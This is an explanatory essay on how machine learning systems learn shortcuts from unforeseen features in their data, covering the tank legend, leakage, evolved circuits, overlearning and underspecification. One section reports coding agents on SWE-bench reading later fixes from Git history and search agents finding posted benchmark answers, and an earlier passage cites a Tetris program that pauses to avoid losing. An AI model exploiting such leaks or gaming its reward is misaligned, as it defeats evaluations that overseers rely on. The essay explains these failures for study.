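# How machine learning systems learn wrong lessons from data their designers did not foresee

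## The tank story and what a wrong lesson is

In machine learning, a computer program's rule for turning an input into an answer comes from examples instead of from a programmer. The examples often contain information that the people who gathered them never noticed, and the rule can come to depend on it. A *wrong lesson* is a learned rule that works on the data designers use to build and test a system but fails in actual use. The best-known illustration is a story about photographs of tanks.

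In Yudkowsky's (2008) version of the story, the US Army wanted to detect camouflaged enemy tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They used half of each set to train a neural network, a program made of many simple linked calculations, adjusting the strengths of the links until it classified all 100 training photographs correctly. It then correctly classified the 100 photographs they had kept back. But when the Pentagon tested the network on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

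The researchers in the story sensibly kept half the photographs out of training. A network can memorise the 100 photographs it is trained on and be useless on any others, but the perfect score on the second half ruled this out. However, the second half had the same flaw as the first, because in both the tanks were photographed under cloud and the bare forest in sunshine. A cloud detector and a tank detector would both have scored 100 out of 100, so the researchers could not tell from the test which of the two they had built. To find out, they needed photographs in which tanks and clouds no longer went together.

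### Where the story comes from

Nobody has produced a record of these events. A LessWrong contributor who reprinted Yudkowsky's passage in *Machine learning and unintended consequences* had once come across a source but could not find it again, and other readers joined the search. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman (2015) traced the story to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of artificial intelligence, who called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that same year in almost the same words, but left out the word "legend". Neither text gives a source, and both have the tanks out on the sunny day, the reverse of Yudkowsky's version.

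Kaufman thought the story was probably invented. Its earliest tellers already doubted it, and although many people must have worked on such projects, none had come forward to say what happened. The essayist Gwern Branwen then collected as many versions as he could find for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs, whether the tanks were real or plywood, and how anyone noticed the mistake. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, said that technicians at the photographic laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently, which made one set of pictures slightly darker. He was as vague about the tanks as everyone else, but he could describe in detail another machine, which separated Bach's chorales from those of students by the notes in one corner of the page, because he had spotted that trick himself.

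The most likely origin of the story is a remark from the audience at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a speaker explain how to train a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin objected that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the net might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not report that anyone checked whether it had.

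Gwern's candidate for the research behind that talk is a project at the Philco Corporation. Kanal and Randall (1964), in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, described a two-level statistical procedure for finding complex targets in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough on tanks for the Army agency sponsoring the project to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure. Before classifying a photograph, the system applied a Laplacian, which replaces the brightness of each point with a measure of how far that point differs from its neighbours. Brightening the whole scene by the same amount does not change those differences. In preliminary work two years earlier, the same group had noted that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale". This counts heavily against the legend, because a classifier that receives only the differences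 cannot succeed by measuring how much light there was that day.

This is better evidence about the published system than about the talk. We are guessing from the date and subject that Fredkin was listening to a talk on the Philco work, and Gwern allows that Fredkin's question may have prompted the processing that answers it. Other groups were also working on tanks. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a technical report that the CIA later released, covers "tanks-versus-background" experiments with a different learning program. Secrecy could also have hidden a failure as easily as a success. Still, after more than fifty years there is no document and no named witness, only a reasonable question that people later retold as fact. Gwern seems right to call the story an urban legend.

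He would also like people to stop telling the tank story. He thinks the underlying problem is real but exaggerated, because modern systems train on varied data and their mistakes tend to provide the examples that correct them. Researchers still use the story as a label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists "the tank legend" among the field's names for a problem that the paper documents with real cases.

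### How a system learns from examples

Each training example in the story has two parts, a photograph and a *label*, which is the right answer ("tank" or "no tank"). The network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, one or more for each point. A *feature* is any property of those numbers that a rule could use, such as the outline of a gun barrel or the average brightness of the top third of the picture. The researchers meant the network to use the *intended feature*, the shape of the tank. *Training* means repeatedly showing the network a photograph, comparing its answer with the label, and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the error. The researchers could convey what they wanted only through the labels, which in this collection matched the weather as well as they matched the tanks.

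Engineers have long treated designing a recogniser from sample patterns and testing it as separate jobs. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) described them as two distinct and consecutive processes. The usual test today is the *held-out test*, in which designers split their collection at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same *distribution*, meaning the same mixture of cases in the same proportions. For the tank photographs, the distribution includes how often a tank appears, from what angle, through which camera and in what weather. A high held-out score is therefore good evidence that the recogniser will do well on further photographs from the same source.

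It is much weaker evidence about photographs from anywhere else. A *distribution shift* occurs when the data a system processes in use differ from its training data, as the Pentagon's photographs did.

Geirhos and colleagues built a small version of the problem by training a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned only where the shapes appeared.

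At least three rules would have passed the first test: judge by shape, judge by position, or count the white points, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures shows that shape was the intended rule. Position is a *shortcut* here, an unintended feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The statistical link between position and answer is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it does not hold in the conditions of use.

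### Overfitting and badly chosen objectives

Held-out tests are designed to catch *overfitting*. An overfitted rule gives right answers on the training examples but wrong ones on held-out examples from the same source, usually because it depends on accidental details of individual examples. If the network had memorised the 100 training photographs, the researchers would have discovered this when they tested it on the photographs they had set aside. A network that has learned a wrong lesson passes that test, because the pattern it learned is present throughout the collection. People who retell the tank story often confuse the two. In some of the versions that Gwern collected, the network already fails on the photographs set aside, which makes it a story about overfitting.

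A badly chosen objective is a different fault from misleading data. One program that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game, because its score rewarded not losing and a paused game is never lost. Pausing would work in every future game too, so more Tetris data would not have helped. The tank researchers had asked for the right thing, correct answers about tanks, but their photographs were not varied enough to define it, and more varied ones would have helped. Gwern points out that better learning makes a wrong objective worse, since the system pursues it more effectively.

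Geirhos and colleagues still classify the Tetris program as shortcut learning, because it too found a solution its designers did not intend. The two kinds of failure do have that in common, but grouping them together hides which repair is needed. A system that learned the wrong lesson from its data needs different data, while the Tetris program needs a different score.

### When a shortcut becomes a failure

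Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of any of this, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) remarks before offering one more. A compact proposal comes from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). Let y be the right answer, c the core feature (roughly, the intended one) and s some other feature. Then s is spurious if it adds information about the answer during training and adds none in use:

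P_train(y | c, s) ≠ P_train(y | c), while P_use(y | c, s) = P_use(y | c)

Here P(y | c) is the probability of each answer once c is known. Whether the definition fits the tank story depends on what c is. If c is the actual presence of a tank, it determines the label, so the weather adds no information and does not count as spurious, even though the network used it. If c is what a camera can pick up of a well-hidden tank, it leaves some doubt about the label. The weather removes that doubt in the training photographs, so it counts as spurious. The definition therefore covers cases in which the intended feature is hard to read, but misses those in which a system ignores a clear one.

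Learning a shortcut is also not yet the same as failing because of it. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) works this out for a model with one dependable feature and one shortcut whose link to the answer varies from place to place. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tank's outline gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time everywhere, and that the weather gives it 95 per cent of the time in the training photographs. Training then favours the weather. What follows depends on where the system goes:

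- Where the weather is right 85 per cent of the time, the shortcut still beats the outline and nobody has cause to complain.
- At 60 per cent it does worse than the outline would have done, though better than a coin.
- Below 50 per cent a coin would be better.

In the story, the network did no better than chance on the Pentagon's photographs, as one would expect if weather and tanks were unrelated in them. If the Pentagon had photographed its tanks only in sunshine and its empty forest only under cloud, the network would have got nearly everything wrong. Whether a rule is a wrong lesson therefore depends on where it is used, since the same network can work well enough in one place and be useless in another.

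### Relationships that are real but unwanted

Some of the correlations that designers object to also hold outside the data. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) sort these correlations by origin, using the example of a system that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. If only the waterbird pictures in a collection happen to carry a photographer's signature, the link between signature and bird exists only in that collection. The tank story's clouds are of this type. The link between waterbirds and water also holds outside the collection, because waterbirds spend more time around water. A rule that relies on the background will therefore classify most birds correctly in most places, though it will misclassify a duck on a lawn. Steinmann and colleagues call both links spurious because the designers wanted a judgement about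 the bird. They add that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's characteristics would be the spurious one.

Much of this confusion comes from the word "spurious". In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but it can still be useful. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and how bright the night is, so a bright night is a reasonable guide to the tide although neither causes the other. That example comes from *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), which examined 287 papers to see what machine learning researchers mean by the term. Only 12 relied on causation. The most common meaning, found in 126 papers, was that a correlation does not carry over to new data. In 104 papers it meant that the correlation was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful,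 and in 53 that a human would not have used it (some papers used more than one meaning).

Only the first complaint describes a wrong lesson, because the others can apply to a rule that works. For example, most chief executives of large American companies are men, and an image generator that answers a request for "a CEO" with men in suits reflects that fact. Critics object that it reinforces a stereotype, and they may be right, but new photographs of real executives would not show that the generator is inaccurate, so someone has to decide whether it should depict the world as it is or as it might be.

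Filters for abusive comments fall in between. Abusive comments online often mention minority groups, so the correlation is real and stable, as Bell and Wang note. But a filter that relies on it will flag harmless comments in which people call themselves gay or lesbian. The filter's rule is invalid for those comments, even if it works well on average, and a held-out test that reports only average performance can miss the fault.

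## How unforeseen information reaches a learning system

In the tank story, the researchers took the two sets of photographs on different days. A camera pointed at a tank also records the light, so the photographs captured the difference in weather without anyone intending it. Most unforeseen information gets into the data this way, as a by-product of something the designers had to do anyway, such as storing specimens, numbering patients or running a circuit on a real chip.

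### Traces of how the data was collected

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, made much the same mistake with insects in a project to automate surveys of small animals in streams and soil. Oregon State University's *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science* shows one of the project's machines. A specimen drops into alcohol, a pump carries it under a microscope, and a jet of liquid turns it so that the camera gets a good view of its back. According to Dietterich's account, reprinted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the group had 54 classes of insect in vials, which were boxed by class. Student workers photographed one box, and therefore one class, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they differed from day to day.

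A group trained a classifier to identify insects in photographs. Each class had been photographed on a different day, and the bubbles in the pictures varied by day, so they also indicated the class. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affect the answer, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

Dietterich's advice is to randomise always, "even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had photographed the vials in shuffled order, the bubbles would still have been in the pictures, but each day's bubbles would have appeared with many different insects and would have predicted nothing. Shuffling would also have dealt with a lamp that dimmed over the week or a lens that somebody knocked on Thursday. It would have worked even if nobody had noticed these problems, whereas cleaning the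 pictures would have required someone to notice the bubbles first.

The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, to identify fish species in pictures from cameras fixed on fishing boats. Each picture also showed the deck, and different boats caught different fish, so a network could use the boat to predict the species. Shperber (2017), in *What I’ve learned from Kaggle’s fisheries competition*, describes how a network already trained on everyday photographs could reach about 99 per cent accuracy on the competition's training images. When he and his partner kept one entire boat out of training and tested the network on that boat's pictures, accuracy fell to little better than guessing.

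The network could recognise the boat. Many pictures were also nearly identical because the cameras never moved, so a random split put near-copies of the same scene in both the training and test sets. Holding out a boat removes both advantages, so we cannot tell from Shperber's result how much each contributed.

The organisers later released some 12,000 further images and ranked the entries again. They scored entries by log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers and is better when lower. The best score was about 0.2 in the first ranking and 1.06 in the second, where the sample entry that the organisers had published as a baseline finished 30th. At least one entrant had deliberately used the link between boat and species when his program could not find the fish in a picture. This helped until the new images arrived, all of them from other boats. The new images also differed in quality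 and in the size of the fish, so the change of boats cannot explain the whole decline in performance.

If one camera takes most of the pictures of one class, a network can learn to recognise the camera from traces that people would be unlikely to notice, then infer the class from the camera. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020) examines this problem. Its evidence suggests that the network relies on very fine detail in the image, possibly left by the camera's processing software, more than on overall colour or lens distortion.

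Sometimes the two classes in a dataset come from different sources. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained networks to separate criminals from non-criminals using what they described as identity photographs. After heavy criticism, they explained that the criminals' photographs were government-issued, while most of the others had been taken by organisations such as law firms and estate agents for their websites. A network could therefore have done well by distinguishing official portraits from corporate ones. Nobody has directly tested whether this happened, but Gwern is, with reason, highly sceptical of the original result.

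Large public image collections have their own distinctive traces, but these seldom ruin what a system learns. In one comparison that Gwern discusses, a simple program could guess better than chance which collection a picture came from. A car recogniser trained on one collection, ImageNet, scored 57 per cent on ImageNet's cars and 36 per cent on another collection's. That is a serious drop, but the recogniser had evidently learned something about cars as well as about ImageNet.

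### Leakage

Many of these accidents are what data miners call *leakage*. *Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2011) defines it as the introduction of information about the target (the answer a system has to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether information is legitimate depends on when the system has to make its prediction. For example, a bank may want to predict, on the day of application, which borrowers will default, using old records that include the number of calls each borrower received from debt collectors. That column will predict default extremely well in training, but it will be empty for new applicants.

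Kaufman and colleagues distinguish leakage through features from leakage through training examples. The debt collectors' calls are a leaking feature, and checking whether anyone could have known this value when the prediction was due would catch them. Leakage through examples happens when the training set contains information about the particular cases in the test, as with the near-identical pictures of fish. Each picture is fine to learn from unless its near-duplicate is in the test.

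Collection traces and leakage overlap, but they are different problems. A new picture from a fishing boat will still show the boat, so the model has all its inputs when it is used, but the boat no longer reliably indicates the species. The bank's model has a simpler problem, since its best input does not yet exist when the model is used.

Competitions provide the clearest cases, because winners explain how they won. In the KDD Cup of 2008, entrants had to find cancers in data from mammograms. *Breast Cancer Identification* (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008) lists the predictive information in the patient identifier among the most important parts of the winning solution. An identifier is supposed to be an arbitrary number. But if an organiser pools patients from several sources, each with its own range of numbers and its own proportion of cancers, the number indicates the patient's risk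 by indicating the source. A learner can use this pattern without any information about the sources, because it only has to find that cancer is more common in one range of numbers than in another.

Leakage can also come from outside the data. In a 2011 contest to predict links in a social network, the organisers removed the users' names. The winners collected their own copy of the public network, matched its pattern of connections to the anonymised data, and looked up many of the answers.

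*Leakage in data mining* (2012), the longer version of the paper by Kaufman and colleagues, recommends that people storing data record what each item may legitimately help to predict, and then strictly separate the data used for learning from the cases awaiting prediction. This works when the designers control the collection. Someone who receives a finished table often cannot tell when each value was added, and can only look for signs of leakage, such as an implausibly good result.

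Kapoor and Narayanan have tried to find out how much of this gets into published science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their later list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reached 30 fields and 648 papers in May 2024. It collects 41 reviews by other researchers as well as themselves, and the rates vary widely:

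| Field and year of review | Papers checked | Papers with errors | Kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | Illegitimate features, information from the future, related cases in training and test data |
| Clinical epidemiology, 2019 | 71 | 48 | Choosing features with the help of the test data |
| Computer security, 2022 | 30 | 22 | Several, including illegitimate features |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | No separate test data, or processing both sets together |
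| Software engineering, 2018 | 58 | 11 | Information from the future |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | Related cases in training and test data |

The total does not show how common leakage is in science, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan's commentary on the count, suggests that the total is a vast underestimate, since in many fields a systematic search finds errors in most of the papers sampled. Medical fields dominate the list, and Kapoor and Narayanan suspect this is because medical researchers check one another's work more carefully.

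Nor is it a count of wrong lessons. Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly than the definition above, for three groups of fault:

- The researchers did not keep training and test data properly apart.
- The model used features it should not have had, such as a stand-in for the answer.
- The test data came from a different distribution from the one the scientific claim was about.

Fourteen of the 41 reviews found papers with no separate test set. This is a flaw in how those papers measured performance, and their models may or may not have learned anything wrong. Only seven reviews list illegitimate features, the fault that most directly leads a model to learn something wrong. The tank story belongs to the third group.

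Kapoor and Narayanan examined civil war prediction themselves. They checked 12 papers and found errors in four, all of which had reported that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In some of the four, the researchers had filled gaps in the data using training and test cases together, and in another they had used variables that stood in for the outcome. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four. Kapoor and Narayanan had to review the code to find the errors, because none was visible in the papers.

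### Physical side channels

In the 1930s and 1940s the Soviet army trained dogs to run at tanks. According to Gwern, the programme failed partly because the dogs had practised on Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks used petrol. The trainers had thought about what a tank looks like, but the dogs also learned the smell of its fuel, so in battle they sought out Soviet tanks.

Machines can also pick up information their designers did not intend them to sense. The best examples come from *evolutionary search*, in which a computer generates many random designs, scores them, copies the best with small random changes and repeats the cycle thousands of times. The "data" here is whatever the designs encounter during scoring, since there are no labelled examples. Anything in that environment that raises the score can shape the result.

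Karl Sims used the method in 1994 to evolve simulated creatures that walked and swam. He warned that any fault in the simulated physics that let energy appear from nowhere, even a rounding error, would "inevitably be discovered and exploited". If the simulation did not conserve momentum exactly, creatures could evolve paddles that used the error to propel them at great speed. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that early walking machines evolved on his company's Connection Machine exploited a rounding error in the hardware that does arithmetic with fractions. The programmers had not known about the error, and a gait that depends on it works only on a computer with the same fault.

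In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish two tones. He scored each candidate on a real chip, whose connections software could rewrite, rather than in a simulator. Engineers normally treat such a chip as a grid of on-off switches and use a clock to keep them in step. Thompson provided no clock and let evolution use any other physical behaviour of the silicon, hoping for something unusual. The resulting circuit was small and separated the tones, but it was very hard to explain. Some of its cells had no connection through which they could have affected the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them at a constant value. These cells presumably acted on their neighbours through the power supply or stray electrical effects. The same design did worse on a different part of the same chip because evolution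 had fitted it to one patch of silicon.

In *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces its own regular signal. They scored transistor circuits by their output signal. To their surprise, some of the successful circuits were radios, which used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified a signal from nearby computers instead of producing their own. These circuits would have been useless as oscillators in a room without the computers.

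Neither team had supplied the crucial information in any file. Inspecting the inputs would have revealed nothing wrong, because one experiment's intended input was a pair of tones and the other experiment had no input.

### Attributes that nobody supplied

A network can infer race from the pixels of a face photograph, even when the data has no label for race. Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov studied this in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They use *overlearning* to mean that a model trained for one simple purpose also learns to represent attributes that are not part of that purpose.

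A network turns a picture into an answer in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers, called a *representation*, that the next stage uses. Song and Shmatikov trained a network to classify faces by gender, then trained a second classifier to predict race from the first network's representations alone. The representations revealed race, and even individual identity, though the first network needed neither to decide between two genders. In *Runaway*, an account of a talk by Shmatikov, Grossman reports that this extended to races absent from the training pictures. In another of Shmatikov's examples, a program trained to judge whether a text was positive or negative also learned to infer who wrote it.

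This is probably because the same low-level properties are useful for many tasks. A network that measures jaw shape or skin texture to classify gender has already measured much of what it would need to classify race, even if it is never rewarded for classifying race. The same can happen with medical images, where networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays in which doctors cannot see it.

These experiments show that the model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. A gender classifier may encode race in its representations and still give answers that do not depend on race. But later training could then use race if race predicts the answer in the new data. Shmatikov therefore thinks people concerned with security and privacy should ask not only whether a model learned its task well, but also what else it learned.

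### Answers within an agent's reach

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or opening web pages, instead of giving a single answer. Its designers give it a task and an environment to work in, which may contain things they have forgotten about.

SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, gives an agent a real software project and a description of a real bug to fix. Automatic checks test whether the fix works. Its designers took the bugs from public projects whose programmers had already fixed them, and set each project back to its state before the fix. But the projects are kept in Git, a system that stores old and new versions together, so setting the visible files back does not remove the later versions, including the fix.

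In September 2025 Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported the consequence on the benchmark's public issue tracker under the title *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation*. Agents had run ordinary Git commands that list a project's history, and the output included changes made after the date of the bug, including the fix. His examples came from more than one company's models. Programmers have good reason to look through a project's history, so the commands are not in themselves evidence of an attempt to cheat. They still spoil the measurement, because an agent working on a newly reported bug would have no existing fix to find.

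This leakage occurs in a test, where the model is not learning. Training agents in projects prepared the same way, however, would teach them a wrong lesson. The reward signal, a score used to make some outputs more likely than others, usually depends on whether automatic checks pass, and they pass for a copied repair as well as for an original one. Training would therefore favour searching the project's history for repairs, which would look like programming skill until an agent faced a problem whose answer was not in the history.

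Access to the live web creates the same problem on a larger scale, because people publish tests along with their answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han and colleagues, 2025) found that agents answering benchmark questions with a search tool sometimes opened copies of the benchmark, including the correct answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Designers cannot rule this out by inspecting the web in advance, because someone may post the answers after they check.

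### Why deleting a field rarely removes its information

The obvious response to unwanted information is to delete it. Suppose that the fish competition had supplied a column naming the boat, and that the organisers had removed it. Write b for the boat and x for everything that remains, including the picture. The best possible prediction from what remains is

P(species | x) = Σ_b P(species | x, b) × P(b | x)

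A learner without the boat column can do as well as one that estimates from the picture how likely each boat is, then averages the predictions it would have made for each, weighted by those probabilities. Deleting the column therefore helps only to the extent that the picture is a poor guide to the boat. In an invented example, two boats have equally many pictures, albacore tuna makes up 90 per cent of one boat's catch and 10 per cent of the other's, and the colour of the deck identifies the boat correctly 95 per cent of the time. With the column, a learner that ignores the fish can give albacore a probability of 90 per cent on the first boat. Without it, the same learner can use that boat's usual deck colour to give albacore a probability of 86 per cent (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), which is four percentage points lower.

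Deleting an answer from data can also leave traces that reveal it. In a second medical contest of 2008, which Rosset and his colleagues also won, entrants had to diagnose pneumonia from hospital files. The organisers removed the values that contained the diagnosis, but entrants could detect the gaps, which showed which patients had pneumonia. Similarly, someone who deletes a Git branch containing a fix may leave behind a tag that points to the fix, or a log of the project's earlier states.

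Removing an attribute from inside a model is no easier. According to Grossman, Shmatikov gave three objections to censoring what a network represents: designers don't know what to censor, they can't censor something their training data doesn't represent, and censoring reduces accuracy on the original task. Some information also can't be deleted from the data because no particular field or passage contains it. For example, a model can pick up another model's traits from text that never mentions them.

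Deletion can work when designers know exactly which information is irrelevant. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* tests this on models that predict which of two search programs will do better on a mathematical problem. Both programs look for the lowest value of a function, using only the order of the values they find, not the size of the gaps between them. The prediction models, however, received measurements based on the values themselves. The researchers first rescaled every problem's values to run from 0 to 1, a standard way to remove irrelevant differences of scale. They then stretched the test problems' values unevenly without changing their order. Both search programs behaved exactly as before, so the correct predictions stayed the same.

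The predictions nevertheless got much worse. Their R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. Rescaling had removed the overall size of the values but left the relative gaps, and the model had been relying on those gaps. When the researchers removed the gaps by replacing each value with its rank (lowest, second lowest and so on), R² stayed at 0.66 on both sets. However, the version with ranks scored lowest of the methods they compared on the original test problems, so a designer who chose by the ordinary held-out test would have put the gaps back in.

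## Why training settles on the unintended rule

Training adjusts a network's parameters many thousands of times, each time in whatever direction reduces its error on the collected examples, whether or not the change brings the network closer to the intended rule. Designers select in a similar way when they compare models by their held-out scores and keep any feature that raises the score, relevant or not. The unintended rule may fit the examples better than the intended one. If both fit equally well, which one the network learns depends on something other than the data.

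### Rules that pass the same test

Geirhos and colleagues arrange the rules that a network could learn into four classes, each contained in the one before it:

- all possible rules, including useless ones, such as answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white point (the moons are white too);
- rules that give the right answers on the training pictures, including those that only memorise them;
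- rules that also give the right answers on held-out pictures from the same source;
- the intended rule, which still works when the source changes.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. Judging by shape and judging by position both gave the right answers on the training images and on test images drawn from the same distribution, and the network learned to judge by position.

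Which rule a network learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the assumptions that make some rules easier for it to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace these assumptions to the network's architecture, its training data, the score it is trained to improve and the procedure that adjusts its numbers. Their star-and-moon network was fully connected, so each point of the picture had its own connections and "white in the top right corner" was an easy rule to represent. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small detectors everywhere in the picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented it from using position. It might still have counted white points, so changing the architecture would have removed one shortcut without guaranteeing the intended rule.

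### When the shortcut is the better rule

Suppose, with invented figures, that we blur the pictures until even the best reading of the shape is right only 85 per cent of the time. We also move some of the stars and moons, so that position matches the label in 95 per cent of the training pictures. Stars and moons are equally common, and the two cues are independent given the label. Among the stars, for instance, a misleading position is no more likely when the shape is hard to read.

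The best way to combine such evidence is to add up *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A source that is right with probability q contributes ln(q / (1 − q)) towards whichever answer it indicates:

shape: ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

position: ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

Let a be +1 if the shape looks like a star and −1 if it looks like a moon, and let b be +1 if the position indicates a star and −1 if it indicates a moon. The log-odds that the picture shows a star are then 1.73a + 2.94b. If shape and position agree, the log-odds of their shared answer are 4.68, a probability of about 99 per cent. If they disagree, the log-odds of the answer that position indicates are 1.21, a probability of about 77 per cent. The best predictor therefore always gives the answer that position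 indicates. It is right 95 per cent of the time, and more pictures of the same kind would only confirm the weights.

If the match between position and answer falls to 50 or 10 per cent, the predictor's accuracy falls to the same figure. A rule that used only the blurred shape would have scored 85 per cent in all three conditions.

The predictor's confidence also becomes badly misleading. When position matches the answer only 10 per cent of the time, shape and position agree in 22 per cent of pictures. In those pictures, the predictor's confidence is 99 per cent, but it is right 39 per cent of the time. In the rest, its confidence is 77 per cent and it is right about 2 per cent of the time. Shape changes the predictor's confidence but never its answer, so someone who checked only whether shape affected the output would find that it did.

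*Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports an experiment on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone can predict the label at most 75 per cent of the time. Each digit is also red or green, and the colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time in one part of the training data and 80 per cent in the other. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1 per cent on the training data and 23.7 per cent on a test in which colour matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. The same kind of network, trained on grey digits, scored 73 per cent on the test. The first network did a little better than the 10 per cent that colour alone would have given it, so it had learned something about shape, but not enough to be useful. It had probably also memorised some training examples, since following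 colour would have given only about 85 per cent on the training data.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this a *structural failure* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A predictor can get the best possible score under the training conditions only by relying on a feature that fails when the system is deployed. In the star-and-moon example, a designer who made the network ignore position would see its held-out score fall from 95 to 85 per cent, and might well undo the change.

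The same trade-off appears in models that predict which of two search programs will do better. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a model that received all the measurements had an R² of 0.85 before stretching and 0.23 after. A model that received only the measurements that stretching leaves unchanged had an R² of 0.45 both times.

### When the data does not choose

If we sharpen the blurred pictures until shape is also right 95 per cent of the time, the two weights become equal. Always following shape and always following position now both score 95 per cent, so the held-out test does not distinguish the two rules. If position is later right only 10 per cent of the time, the shape rule still scores 95 per cent but the position rule scores 10. The intended rule does as well as the position rule in training, but nothing in training favours it, a problem known as *underspecification*.

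D'Amour and colleagues define it in terms of risk. Let F be the set of predictors that a given kind of model can represent, P the distribution of the training data, and ℓ(f(X), Y) the penalty when a predictor f receives an input X whose right answer is Y. The risk of f is its average penalty:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], averaged over (X, Y) drawn from P

A training pipeline, meaning the model, the data and the training procedure together, is underspecified if it could return many different predictors whose risk is close to the lowest possible. This does no harm if these predictors all behave alike in use. If they behave differently on other data, the pipeline may return an unsound predictor even though there is a sound one among them.

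D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with no neural network. In it, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate that difference but not β and D separately. For example, with invented figures, β = 0.5 a day and D = 5 days give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so do β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is 23 per cent with the first and 40 per cent with the second. In the paper's simulations, forecasts that fitted the early data equally well had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

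Structural failure and underspecification should also produce different results when someone repeats the training. Copies of the network should fail in much the same way if the data rewards the shortcut, and in different ways if the data leaves the choice open. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices during training. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

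The seed therefore affected behaviour that the ordinary test did not measure. But all 50 copies did badly on the pixelated images, and the average fall of 56 points was far larger than the differences between copies. Underspecification explains those differences, and something else, such as a shared shortcut or the loss of detail in the pixelated images, must explain the fall common to every copy.

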